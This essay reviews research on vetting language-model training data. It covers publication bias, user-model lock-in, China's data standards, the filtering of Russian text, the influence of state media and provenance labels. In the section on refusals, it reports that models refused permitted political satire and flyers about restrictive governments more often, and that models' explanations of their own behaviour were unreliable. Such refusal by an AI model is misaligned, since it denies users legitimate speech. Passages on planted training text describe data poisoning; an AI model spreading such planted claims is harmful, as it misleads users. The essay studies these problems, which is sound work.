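Peer-reviewed journals are an obvious source for a vetted corpus, but they publish positive results far more readily than negative ones. Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, modelled how this bias affects which claims become accepted as fact. In the model, researchers test a claim repeatedly, and readers update their belief in it by Bayes' rule, wrongly assuming that journals publish every result. When belief passes a threshold such as 99.9 per cent, testing stops and the claim is accepted as fact.

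If researchers ran 1,000 tests of a false claim and 5 per cent supported it by chance, they would get 50 positive results and 950 negative ones. If they published every positive result but only one in ten negative results, 95 negative results would reach print, and about a third of the published papers would support the false claim.

Each positive paper multiplies a reader's odds on the claim by 0.60/0.05, or 12. Each negative paper divides them by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. One positive paper and two negative ones therefore roughly double the odds. A reader who starts at even odds and sees 27 papers in that proportion ends up at almost 900 to one in favour of the false claim, even though 18 of the papers are negative. If researchers published half of their negative results, only about one paper in ten would be positive, and the reader would soon reject the claim.

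Nobody in this example has cheated, and publication rates this low do occur. Nissen and colleagues cite a study of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator. Researchers published 37 of the 38 positive trials. They published only eight of the 24 negative trials, and presented five of those eight as positive. The study also counts somewhat in favour of official bodies, because the regulator's records revealed the missing trials. A vetted corpus that included such records would be better than one limited to journals.

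Demanding more evidence doesn't reliably solve the problem. If the average published paper moves belief in the wrong direction, requiring more papers moves it further that way. When a quarter of tests gave false positives and researchers published fewer than about 30 per cent of their negative results, stricter standards made readers more likely to accept a false claim. A vetting body that admitted only claims with many supporting papers would have the same problem.

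Nissen and colleagues argue against any selective publication. A principle of decision theory holds that, if reading takes no time or effort, a rational reader does no better on average by ignoring evidence. But Nissen and colleagues also point out that a reader who only counts papers for and against a claim may sometimes do better when somebody removes part of the evidence. A language model in pretraining is closer to the reader who counts, since it learns largely from how often claims appear. So the principle doesn't rule out selecting training text, though it does suggest that whoever selects it should look at everything first.

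Far fewer false claims came to be accepted as fact in a version of the model where negative results became easier to publish as a claim gained acceptance. There is some evidence that negative results do become easier to publish in this way. When biologists proposed that symmetrical animals are more attractive to mates, the first papers all reported strong support, and negative findings appeared in growing numbers once the idea was established. A vetting body that waited for a claim to gain acceptance and then excluded the papers against it would remove the results that might overturn it.

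The model follows one claim at a time and assumes that readers never adjust for publication bias. It also assumes that researchers keep testing a claim until they settle it, whereas real researchers often lose interest in a doubtful one. It shows how false claims can become accepted as fact without bad intent, but it doesn't estimate how many have.

### The feedback loop between users and models

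Models can also affect the beliefs of the people whose text and ratings later train them. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop will lead a population to settle on false beliefs that are very hard to change.

In their mathematical model, an AI adviser and a group of users all try to estimate some quantity. The users make their own imperfect measurements and tell the adviser what they believe. The adviser combines their beliefs and reports the result to everyone. Each user treats the report as independent evidence, although it already includes that user's earlier opinion. The user therefore counts the same evidence twice, passes the inflated confidence back to the adviser, and counts the evidence again in the next round.

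The outcome depends on the number of users multiplied by the adviser's trust in each user and each user's trust in the adviser. If the product is below 1, the repeated evidence fades and the group finds the true value. If it is above 1, the repeated evidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so early errors outweigh everything learned later and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction pushes the product above 1, on a scale where 1 means trusting a source as much as oneself. The researchers note that people tend to give less weight to each opinion as a group grows, and that fact-checking and knowledge from outside the loop work against lock-in.

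They also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small OpenAI model played members of the public and another copy played a trusted authority that summarised their views. The topics came from an online debating forum, and one was whether population decline is good for future generations. On all four topics, opinions started out spread apart and ended up close together near one extreme. This is weak evidence about false beliefs because the questions were largely matters of opinion, the simulated people were told how far to trust the authority, and no new facts arrived to challenge their views.

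The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in what users wrote in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations between ChatGPT models and 167,000 people over a year. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, variety fell on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. Even if users did write about a narrower range of topics, that wouldn't show that they held more false beliefs.

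The hypothesis is not a clear argument against vetting, because the loop depends on models learning from people influenced by earlier models. A developer who trained only on a fixed, approved corpus would cut that link. The link would return if the people approving the text relied on the model's advice. Evans and colleagues feared something similar from a body that used AI systems it had certified itself.

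### Roemmele's case for older texts

In a populist version of the objection, institutional consensus is suspect in itself. In late 2025 the technology writer Brian Roemmele proposed that developers favour older primary texts over that consensus. *Musk Admits Artificial Intelligence Trained from "Approved Information Sources" Only*, a post on the partisan American political site HotAir, quotes his warning about training AI on "the conformist status quo keepers of Wikipedia and Reddit".

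Part of the reasoning is sound. A text written before a consensus formed can't be copying it, so it may supply independent evidence that the later players in the marble game do not. A laboratory record or an original trial report also lets readers check what somebody observed, which a summary may not let them do.

Old texts are independent of today's institutions, but they contain the errors of their own time and lack every later correction. In the research on symmetrical animals, the earliest papers all supported the hypothesis, and a preference for early papers would have selected them. Institutions also influenced old texts, because publishers, universities and sometimes censors decided what reached print, and libraries decided what to keep. There may be no older text at all on a drug introduced ten years ago. A rule that favours older documents is itself a vetting rule, and somebody has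 to choose the cut-off date.

Distrust of institutions can also concentrate authority further. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" with Grok*, Musk planned to have his company's model rewrite that corpus, "adding missing information and deleting errors", and then to retrain the model on the result. One company would then decide what counted as an error in every subject.

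### Freedom to dissent and the dangers of open text

Supporters of vetting can answer that a training corpus has no power over people. Critics can still publish the papers it excludes, colleagues can still read them, and a later corpus can include them if they turn out to be right. This is a good answer as long as people use many sources, because an error in one of several competing models would then do about as much harm as an error in one encyclopedia.

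The answer weakens as people come to depend on one system. In Zollman's model, researchers stop using the new treatment even though nobody forbids it, so evidence about it stops arriving. If most doctors took advice from a single AI model, an error in the vetted text could have the same effect, because few would try a treatment the model advised against. Critics could still object, but they would have less evidence to cite.

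Supporters of vetting can also point out that open text is very different from the sincere debate Mill had in mind. It includes advertising, propaganda and popular myths, and Alber and colleagues caused measurable harm with a tiny share of planted text. Research on biased participants gives this reply only partial support. Rosenstock and colleagues cite a model by Holman and Bruner in which some members of a scientific community care only about persuading the others. Well-connected communities did better in that model, which suggests that contact with many sources is some defence against manipulators. That defence is much weaker in the data voids that Ferentinos and colleagues describe.

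A vetting body could help on such subjects, but it would also be an attractive target. Anyone who controlled the only vetting body could decide all of the training text, rather than just the share they could gain by flooding the web with false pages. Gaining that control is presumably much harder than publishing web pages, so which risk is greater depends on how well the body resists pressure.

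## The case for state-approved training data, and its measured effects

A government can influence training text in ways that no publisher or profession can, by regulating developers, paying for new collections of text and controlling what its country's press puts on the web. Governments defend such intervention as a way to protect public order, since a chatbot used by millions could spread incitement or panic. They also point to foreign states that plant text online and to the shortage of text in their national languages. That shortage leaves models clumsy in those languages and poorly informed about the countries where people speak them.

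These aims are reasonable, but a government also has an interest in what a model says about it. Most measurements of state influence therefore concern political answers rather than, say, medical ones.

### China's rules for training data

China regulates public chatbots through its 2023 Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* traces the rules on sources of training data to Article 7 of the Measures, and the rules on the data's content to Articles 4 and 7. Article 17 requires a security assessment. In March 2024 a national standards committee, TC260, published technical requirements for this assessment, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

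The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard based on those requirements, took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it. It mainly concerns services with "public opinion–shaping attributes or social mobilization capabilities".

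A developer that wants to train on posts from a web forum must sample them before collecting them, and must not collect them if more than 5 per cent of the sample cont ​ains "illegal and unhealthy information". After collecting the posts, it samples them again and applies the same limit. It then filters all the text with keywords, classifiers or human checks, and an assessor tests what remains.

| Stage | What the developer or assessor checks | Pass mark |
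|---|---|---|
| Before collection | A random sample from each source | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy |
| After collection | A random sample from each source | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy |
| After filtering, by hand | At least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| After filtering, by software | At least 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
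| Finished model | A sample of its output | At least 90% acceptable |

The phrase "illegal and unhealthy information" covers 29 kinds of content, including incitement to subvert state power, separatism, harm to the national image, pornography, discrimination and breach of copyright. The 2024 version, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, used a different list of 20 kinds. A source can therefore become unacceptable because officials revise the list, without any new evidence about whether its claims are true.

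The current list includes "false and harmful information" but not ordinary inaccuracy. The standard has a separate category for gross conflicts with "common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception", but it applies to specialised services, such as medical ones, and is not part of the source checks. A page that gave the wrong date for a treaty would probably pass, while an accurate report of a scandal might fail for harming the national image. Developers would also have no reason to remove an error the state endorsed, like the Soviet Union's rejection of genetics. Accuracy matters more in post-training, where developers must sample each batch of labelled examples and redo the batch if they find inaccurate content.

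The sample is also too small to reliably catch a small amount of planted text. If 0.001 per cent of documents were false, the share that Alber and colleagues found harmful, a random sample of 4,000 would include at least one of them only about 4 per cent of the time. Even then, the corpus could pass, because the hand check allows 160 of the 4,000 items to fail. The software check covers far more text but can detect only what its keywords and classifiers recognise. These checks could keep out a source full of banned material, but they offer little protection against the careful sabotage that supporters of vetting fear.

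Developers must also use several sources for each language and "reasonably" combine domestic text with "foreign" text, which includes text from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. They must write at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so the model cannot simply refuse all political questions.

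It is unclear how strictly officials apply all this. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, doubts that they can enforce its stricter parts because competition among Chinese developers is so fierce. A companion standard deals specifically with pretraining data. CSET translated the draft, the Standardization Administration of China's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, but had found no public full text of the final version when it published the translation.

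Rules of this kind remove text, so they don't relieve the shortage of good Chinese text. The Chinese Internet Basic Corpus, a curated collection that reached version 4.0 in September 2026, is meant to help. In *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure*, the translator Cowhig (2026) presumes that the corpus adds books, magazine articles and government documents, and says that its compilers may also have filtered out ideologically suspect material. Training a model on this corpus alone would come close to training it only on officially vetted text.

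### Russian text in a European model

Censorship in one country can give developers elsewhere a reason to filter text from that country. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for 34 European languages that the Latvian company Tilde built with European Union funding. Its developers filtered the Russian text more heavily than any other, and believe no developer had previously filtered training data for state propaganda in this way.

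Bergmanis and colleagues mainly argue that Russian law keeps some views off the web. Public opposition to the war in Ukraine can bring up to 15 years in prison, and since 2023 the law has in effect criminalised public support for LGBT rights. Russian pages on these subjects therefore lean towards the state's position, whatever Russians privately think. A model trained on them would reproduce the result of censorship as if it were agreement. The researchers add that people writing in the model's other languages can and do express a range of views on the same subjects. The argument resembles Mill's point that an opinion's survival is weak evidence for it when nobody is allowed to dispute it.

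Proponents also cite deliberate manipulation. In February 2024 the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a network of more than 190 pro-Russian websites. Investigators later found that the network had published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get them into the training data of language models rather than to reach human readers. In an audit of ten leading chatbots, about a third of the responses repeated the network's false stories.

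Bergmanis and colleagues blocked web addresses in every language, including Russian state outlets that the EU has banned since March 2022 and sites restricted by Latvia's National Electronic Mass Media Council. They call this a legal obligation rather than an editorial choice. They still found anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining text, so they sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups by vocabulary and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5 per cent of the Russian documents. Russian still had 77.5 billion tokens, more than any other human language in the corpus except English, French, German and Polish.

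There is a good argument for removing some of this text, but sorting it by topic is crude. An exile's essay against the war uses much the same vocabulary as a columnist's defence of it, so the filter would tend to delete both. It might even delete a neutral history of the Second World War. Bergmanis and colleagues accept that they may have lost social and cultural nuance from sources such as discussion forums. They did not test for political bias, partly because the usual benchmarks do not cover Baltic languages, and they warn that the model may still repeat Russian propaganda. Nobody yet knows whether the filter made the model's answers more accurate.

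The project offers clear evidence on national languages. About half the training data for EuroLLM, an earlier European model, was in English. Tilde's team instead repeated text in smaller languages up to 2.5 times and gave all the languages equal shares at the beginning and end of training. In a small test, professional editors found fewer than one language error per 100 words in the new model's Latvian, compared with three for EuroLLM and almost ten for Google's Gemma 2. The team attributes results like these to the balance of languages. A government could pay for more Latvian text without deciding which opinions it may contain.

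### What state-written text does to a model

State-approved text reaches models even when no government chooses the training data. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced how this happens in six linked studies, five of them about China.

Researchers began with two collections of text that the Chinese state had written or selected. One held 530,694 newspaper articles based on scripts that the central government had ordered papers to run. The other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping. The researchers then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset of web pages, for documents that shared many five-word sequences with these articles. They found about 3.1 million, or 1.64 per cent of the total. The share ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 per cent among documents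 naming political leaders or institutions, but was close to the overall figure among documents about football or the weather.

Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest came from other sites, where people had copied or reused the wording. A blocklist of official addresses like the one Tilde used would therefore miss most of this material in Chinese.

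Unlike CulturaX, the training data for commercial models is not public, so Waight and colleagues tested the models for signs of memorisation. They gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from the state's text. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of these phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web. This suggests that their training data probably included the state's wording.

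The researchers tested whether such text changes a model's answers by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 13b, a small open model that had seen very little Chinese. One version received articles scripted by the government, another received other articles from state-controlled media on similar topics and from similar dates, and a third received ordinary Chinese web text. All three then had the same English post-training. GPT-4o compared their answers to political questions in Chinese with the original model's. If the extra text had made no difference, each version would have given the more favourable answer about half the time.

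After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80 per cent of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said that it was. The model trained on 64,000 scripted articles said that China was a democracy, while the one trained on ordinary web text still called it an autocracy. Ordinary web text and other state-controlled news also made answers more favourable overall, but by less, so the scripted articles evidently had an effect beyond that of Chinese text or state-controlled news in general.

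The 80 per cent figure probably overstates what 6,400 articles would do to a commercial model. Text that a model sees late in training tends to influence it more, and these articles came last. The model had also seen little earlier Chinese text that could dilute their effect. A corpus from which an authority had removed all dissent would also contain little to dilute the effect of approved text, so the experiment may be a better guide to vetted corpora than to today's chatbots. But it measured how favourable the answers were, not how many were false.

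As Waight and colleagues expected, commercial models answered questions about China more favourably in Chinese than in English. The researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages, translated the answers to hide the original language, and asked nine research assistants to choose the one more favourable to the subject. For questions about China, the assistants chose the answer originally given in Chinese 75.3 per cent of the time. For other subjects they chose it 52.8 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. The difference between languages was greater in larger models. When an AI judge assessed both models, it chose the Chinese answer 84 per cent of the time for GPT-4o and 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5. The difference also appeared with questions that real users had typed.

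The last study compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its language, so that its own media would supply much of the text in that language. Where the press was less free, models tended to answer more favourably about the government in the national language than in English. Where the press was freest, models gave similar answers in both languages or were slightly more critical in the national language. The pattern held when the researchers compared the national language with Spanish or Chinese instead of English. It did not appear when they asked in the same languages about the United States or China.

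Waight and colleagues say that none of the six studies is decisive alone. The comparison of countries shows only a correlation, and people who write in Chinese may have warmer views of China for reasons other than state scripts. Their two collections contain only some of the text the state influences, and no one can compare a commercial model with an otherwise identical one trained without state media. Still, the training experiment and the findings about memorisation make state-influenced text a better explanation than a general difference between languages.

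They think the influence so far has been unintended. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that they found no evidence of governments deliberately trying to shape chatbots' answers. Tilde's team cites evidence about the pro-Russian network which suggests that someone may now be trying to shape those answers deliberately.

The problem persists in newer models. Messing, one of the study's authors, repeated the main tests on models current around the time of publication, this time with 38 countries. The correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation. The newer models also completed the state's phrases much more often than the older ones, and all of them were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Good Authority's *State media control impacts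 the output of US-based LLMs* shows the same pattern across countries for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

In the original study, DeepSeek-R1, which was built under China's own rules, gave answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99 per cent of questions, in English as well as Chinese. When Messing compared nine models, its successor, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was the most favourable to China in both languages. A user of an American model can often get a more critical answer by switching to English, but that would help much less with DeepSeek. These comparisons cannot show how much of the difference comes from DeepSeek's corpus and how much from its post-training.

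The same process can also spread more useful official text. Waight and colleagues ran a smaller study of public health information, using 41 vaccine schedules from more than 59 countries, and concluded that other institutions can influence models much as state media do. They expect the influence to be strongest when an institution publishes a lot, repeats its key phrases consistently, and writes in a language with little other text. A vetted corpus of health guidelines would, by design, contain a lot of official text with consistently repeated phrases, whether the guidelines were right or wrong.

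### How much official text different languages contain

The amount of state media in training data varies widely by language. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (October 2026), Li, Haider and colleagues released a dataset of 118 million state media articles in 114 languages, drawn from the web dataset FineWeb. They labelled each outlet by how much the state controlled what it published. "State media" here includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as controlled outlets such as Russia's RT.

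| Language | Share of all pages from state media | Share of those pages from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 7.7% | 0% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

In languages such as these, the state both improves coverage and gains influence. Excluding all state media would remove more than a sixth of the available Uyghur pages, but keeping it would mean teaching a model Uyghur partly from government-controlled outlets. Māori does not have this problem, because its state-funded pages come from independent broadcasters.

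Li and colleagues' figure for Chinese is only 0.2 per cent, well below the 1.64 per cent that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX. The datasets differ, but much of the gap probably arises because Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own sites, while Waight and colleagues also found copied wording elsewhere. Official text may therefore make up a larger share of the text in a language than a count of official websites suggests.

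State media of all kinds fell from 0.36 per cent of English pages in 2013 to 0.19 per cent in 2025, but the share of those pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39 to 93 per cent. That share jumped in 2016, when pages from controlled outlets more than doubled, and again from late 2024, probably because independent publishers blocked the programs that collect web pages while controlled outlets mostly did not. These figures use labels from 2025, which reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, as controlled. With labels from 2022, the share still rose from 33 to 82 per cent.

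Supporters of approved corpora can fairly point out that a developer who declines to choose sources still gets a sample of the world's journalism that publishers' decisions about access have tilted towards governments. Paying independent publishers for their text would correct some of that tilt without an official list. Models trained on better text could still be influenced by the sources they retrieve. When Li and colleagues had models consult a country's state media about territorial disputes, the answers moved towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners.

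### Refusals to criticise governments

Governments might also affect what models are willing to write. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested this in ten models from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The Board is a group of outside experts that reviews Meta's content decisions, and Meta funds it through an independent trust. In March 2026 its researchers asked the models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five have no such laws or rarely use them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

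The models refused 34 per cent of requests about the first group and 14 per cent of those about the second. All requests were in English and came from an internet address in Australia, where none of the restrictive laws apply. One Claude Sonnet model wrote a flyer against Donald Trump in all five attempts and one against King Charles in all five, but never wrote one against Xi Jinping or the king of Thailand. However, the models refused to give a political opinion equally often for both groups, at 41 per cent.

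The test covered few places and few kinds of request, and models change quickly. It also examined only the models' output, so the Board could not determine the cause of their behaviour. The Board suggests that weak associations learned from training data might explain some of the differences, while post-training more probably explains the most consistent behaviour. Some responses cited local law or a general rule against criticising leaders, but the Board warns that a model's account of its own behaviour is unreliable, and the models often did not apply the supposed rule to Trump.

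Several details suggest that post-training is the larger cause. Waight and colleagues found the strongest effect in the language of the state's text, but the Board asked its questions in English. Favourable propaganda would also be expected to make models praise restrictive governments, yet the models were less likely to say that people should support those governments than permissive ones. When they advised against protesting in restrictive countries, 57 per cent of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12 per cent for permissive countries. That looks more like caution about users' safety, which developers commonly teach in post-training, than support for governments learned from state media.

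Taiwan complicates any explanation based on law alone. It protects political speech, but its refusal rate was the fifth highest of the ten. The models may have learned to treat Taiwan as a sensitive subject, either from text about its dispute with China or from post-training meant to avoid political controversy. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need versions of the same model that differed only in their corpus or only in their post-training, and the Board did not have access to such versions.

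## The case for keeping disputed text and labelling its source

A developer can also keep disputed text and attach a provenance label to each document, giving its source, its date, and any later correction or withdrawal. In the simplest version, the developer puts each document's web address in front of it during pretraining, so that the model can learn to treat sources differently without losing their content.

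Keeping disputed text and labelling its source is a middle position between a vetted corpus and an open one. Mill would probably have preferred it to vetting, because it keeps the critics' arguments in the corpus in their own words. Labelling also takes little extra work, because developers already collect web addresses along with the pages and can label sources without having anyone read 10 trillion tokens.

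### How a label changes what a model learns

Without labels, a model that matches its corpus blends its sources. Suppose that, in the earlier bridge example, the ninety sentences giving 1932 came from a tourist site and the ten giving 1933 came from the engineers' archive. A model trained without source labels would still give 1932 nine times as often as 1933.

A labelled model learns separate probabilities for each source. It gives a probability of nearly 100 per cent to 1932 after the tourist site's address and to 1933 after the archive's. The unlabelled model averaged the two sources' probabilities, weighted by how much text each site supplied. Anyone who trusts the archive can put its address in front of the question and get 1933.

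A label might also help on subjects that the source never covered. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models group truthful writers together by features their texts share, and group untruthful writers in the same way. In support, the paper reports that training a model on one set of facts made it more truthful about other topics. If the proposal is right, the archive's address could make accurate answers more likely even for a bridge that the archive never mentions.

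### Experiments with source addresses

Ordinary pretraining treats all web pages about Apple's Tim Cook alike, from biographies to the joke that "Tim doesn't cook anymore". Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* to explain why they put the name of the website, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document. They left the names out for the last 10 per cent of training because users rarely type one. Without that final phase, the model averaged 50.3 on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7 for an ordinary model.

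With the final phase, a model of 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7 after 160 billion tokens, while an ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to do as well. The score on TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions, rose from 35.2 to 38.5. But the ordinary model reached 37.8 with the extra text, so most of that gain may reflect better learning in general rather than a better choice of sources.

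Putting an address before a question also affected the answers. On a test of everyday knowledge, the model scored 54.7 per cent with no address, 60.9 per cent after the address of a trivia site, and 53.6 per cent after that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. An invented address, factquizmaster.com, also helped. No such site existed, so the model must have been responding partly to the words in the address and not to any record of accuracy.

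Labels may need to be fairly detailed. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compared web addresses with quality scores and topic labels, and found that only the addresses made training faster. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) then tried finer quality scores. With either these scores or web addresses, a model needed only 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without labels. Scores rounded to three levels brought no gain. A simple "approved" or "not approved" label would be coarser still, though it might affect the model's answers even if it didn't speed up training.

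At least one developer has used labels in a much larger model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model that uses 11 billion parameters at a time. Each of its training examples began with labels for content type, language, domain and source. The labels were meant to help the model learn more efficiently from the data, so this is evidence that labelling is practical, not that it makes a model more truthful.

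*MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) came closer to testing whether one model can hold competing answers and choose between them by label. The researchers trained models on English-language news from four continents, putting each article's web address, country and continent before its text. They then asked the models 1,700 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census. Models given labels both in training and with the question outscored models given no labels by 6.7 percentage points at 1 billion parameters and 9.2 at 3 billion. Some of that advantage may come from seeing the country with the question rather than from training on labelled text.

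A stricter comparison, in which every model saw the country with the question, was less encouraging. It tested whether a model leaned towards the right answer for each of two countries when the researchers swapped one for the other. At 3 billion parameters, training with labels raised the success rate from 21.4 to 24.1 per cent, so the model still failed about three times in four. The researchers could not test much larger models, which might do better. Choosing between census agencies is also easier to justify than choosing between medical claims, because each agency is the right answer for its own country.

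The same study gives some support for keeping dissent. When the researchers left out all the news from one continent, the model got worse at predicting that continent's news, and labels did not make up for the loss. Similarly, a label for a group of critics would be of little use if an authority had removed their papers from the corpus.

### How a model comes to rely on a source

Source labels are meant to help a model learn on its own which sources deserve more weight. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li tested this with invented biographies. One-eighth of the training text described people whose details each appeared 100 times. The rest was "junk", drawn from biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. The junk cut the amount of useful information the model could store by a factor of 20. Adding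 a special token before each useful biography reduced the loss to a factor of two.

Nobody told the model what the source token meant. The junk biographies were no less true than the useful ones, only rarer, so the model had learned to favour text that appeared often in its training data. It could learn to favour a popular myth for the same reason.

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) came closer to testing for truth. The researchers gave famous people random aliases, then trained a model on statements identifying who each alias was and on questions and answers about those people. Every statement began with one of two random tags, the first used only for statements that matched the answers and the second only for statements that didn't. For example, if a statement with the first tag identified "xyz" as Cleopatra, the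 training text would also include a question about what xyz did, with the answer "queen".

The researchers then trained the model on statements about new aliases, without questions and answers to check them against. The model absorbed more from statements with the first tag. The difference was small, but it appeared in several model families and grew with model size. This result suggests that a model can learn from a source's record and apply what it learned to the source's later claims.

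That record consists only of agreement with other text in the corpus. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, trained models on conflicting biographies that they attributed to made-up newspapers. When the rest of the text mostly agreed with one group of newspapers, the models came to prefer that group's claims about other people too. When it agreed equally with both groups, they showed almost no preference. The researchers also reversed a model's existing preference for newspaper style over the style of novels by making most of the other text agree with the novels.

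Other sites copy official sources, as Waight and colleagues found with Chinese state text. Each copy would make the original source look more reliable, although it adds no evidence that what the source says is true.

### The value of keeping bad examples

Training on bad text may be useful even without labels, because it can make a model easier to steer away from producing such text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues trained versions of a small model on the same clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan. They then steered each version by shifting its internal activity away from the pattern associated with toxic language. The table gives toxicity scores on one test, where lower is better.

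| Treatment after training | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The version trained on 4chan was more toxic before steering but much less toxic after it. The researchers argue that training on more toxic text gives a model a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which steering can target without disturbing much else. Strong steering noticeably damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text, but weak steering did little harm. The benefit was greatest when 4chan made up about 10 per cent of the training text.

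They also tried two ways of labelling the clean text by its toxicity. These lowered the score on the same test to 22.0 and 19.0, which helped less than adding 4chan text and steering the model weakly. On a second test, the labels made little difference.

It is unclear whether any of this carries over to falsehood. Toxic language is recognisable from its wording, whereas a sentence giving a wrong dose can look like one giving the right dose. Even for toxicity, removal may only slightly weaken a model's ability to recognise it. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), filtering out the most toxic 9 per cent of a corpus reduced a model's toxic output by about 18 per cent and its ability to recognise toxicity by only about 1 per cent.

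### One disputed treatment, handled three ways

Suppose a health ministry recommends a drug for back pain. A corpus contains 80 documents from the ministry that repeat the recommendation, and 20 reports from a trial register that found the drug no better than a dummy pill. A user asks whether the drug works. If the model simply matched its corpus, the three policies would have these results:

| Policy | Probability of "it works" | What the user would get |
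|---|---|---|
| Remove the trial reports | 100% | A recommendation, with no sign of a dispute |
| Count each trial report half as much | 89% | Usually a recommendation, occasionally the opposite |
| Label everything, but ask without a label | 80% | The same mixture as an untouched corpus |
| Label everything, and ask with the ministry's address | Nearly 100% | The ministry's view |
| Label everything, and ask with the trial register's address | Nearly 0% | The critics' view |

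Down-weighting keeps the critics' evidence but makes it less likely to appear in an answer. If the system always gives its most probable answer, the user will never see that evidence. Labelling allows a better answer, because a program could submit the question once with each source's address and report that the ministry recommends the drug but that several trials found no benefit. The user could then ask why the recommendation and the trial results differ.

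However, labels alone don't produce that answer. Most people will ask without naming a source, and they will get the blend. A developer could have the system add an address automatically, but if it always added the ministry's, the user would be no better off than if the trial reports had been removed from the training data. Post-training could perhaps teach a model to compare sources unprompted, but Gao and colleagues did not study how their method interacts with post-training.

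### Wrong labels and leaking falsehoods

Anyone can check a web address, but the label "reliable" is a judgement that may be wrong and mislead the model. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in which a high score always marked the correct option. When they moved the score to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97 to 100 per cent of the time. Telling two of the models to ignore the score made almost no difference. Without any scores, the same models averaged 72 to 78 per cent accuracy, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

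Unlike provenance labels, which mark documents, these scores marked answers, and the training was much narrower than pretraining. But the experiment suggests that an authority that is nearly always right, such as a ministry, could pass on its rare mistakes very effectively. On another set of questions, a model followed a misplaced score 95 per cent of the time if the score had always been right during training, and only 5 per cent of the time if it had been right half the time. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found something similar with tags that were 95 per cent reliable. Their model absorbed false statements with the good tag more than true statements with the bad one, although the training text contained answers that showed which were true.

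A single label is also too crude for a source that is reliable on some subjects but not others. A ministry might provide excellent information about vaccine schedules but poor information about its own performance in an epidemic. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) notes that earlier work on news outlets identified this as a core limitation of rating each source as a whole.

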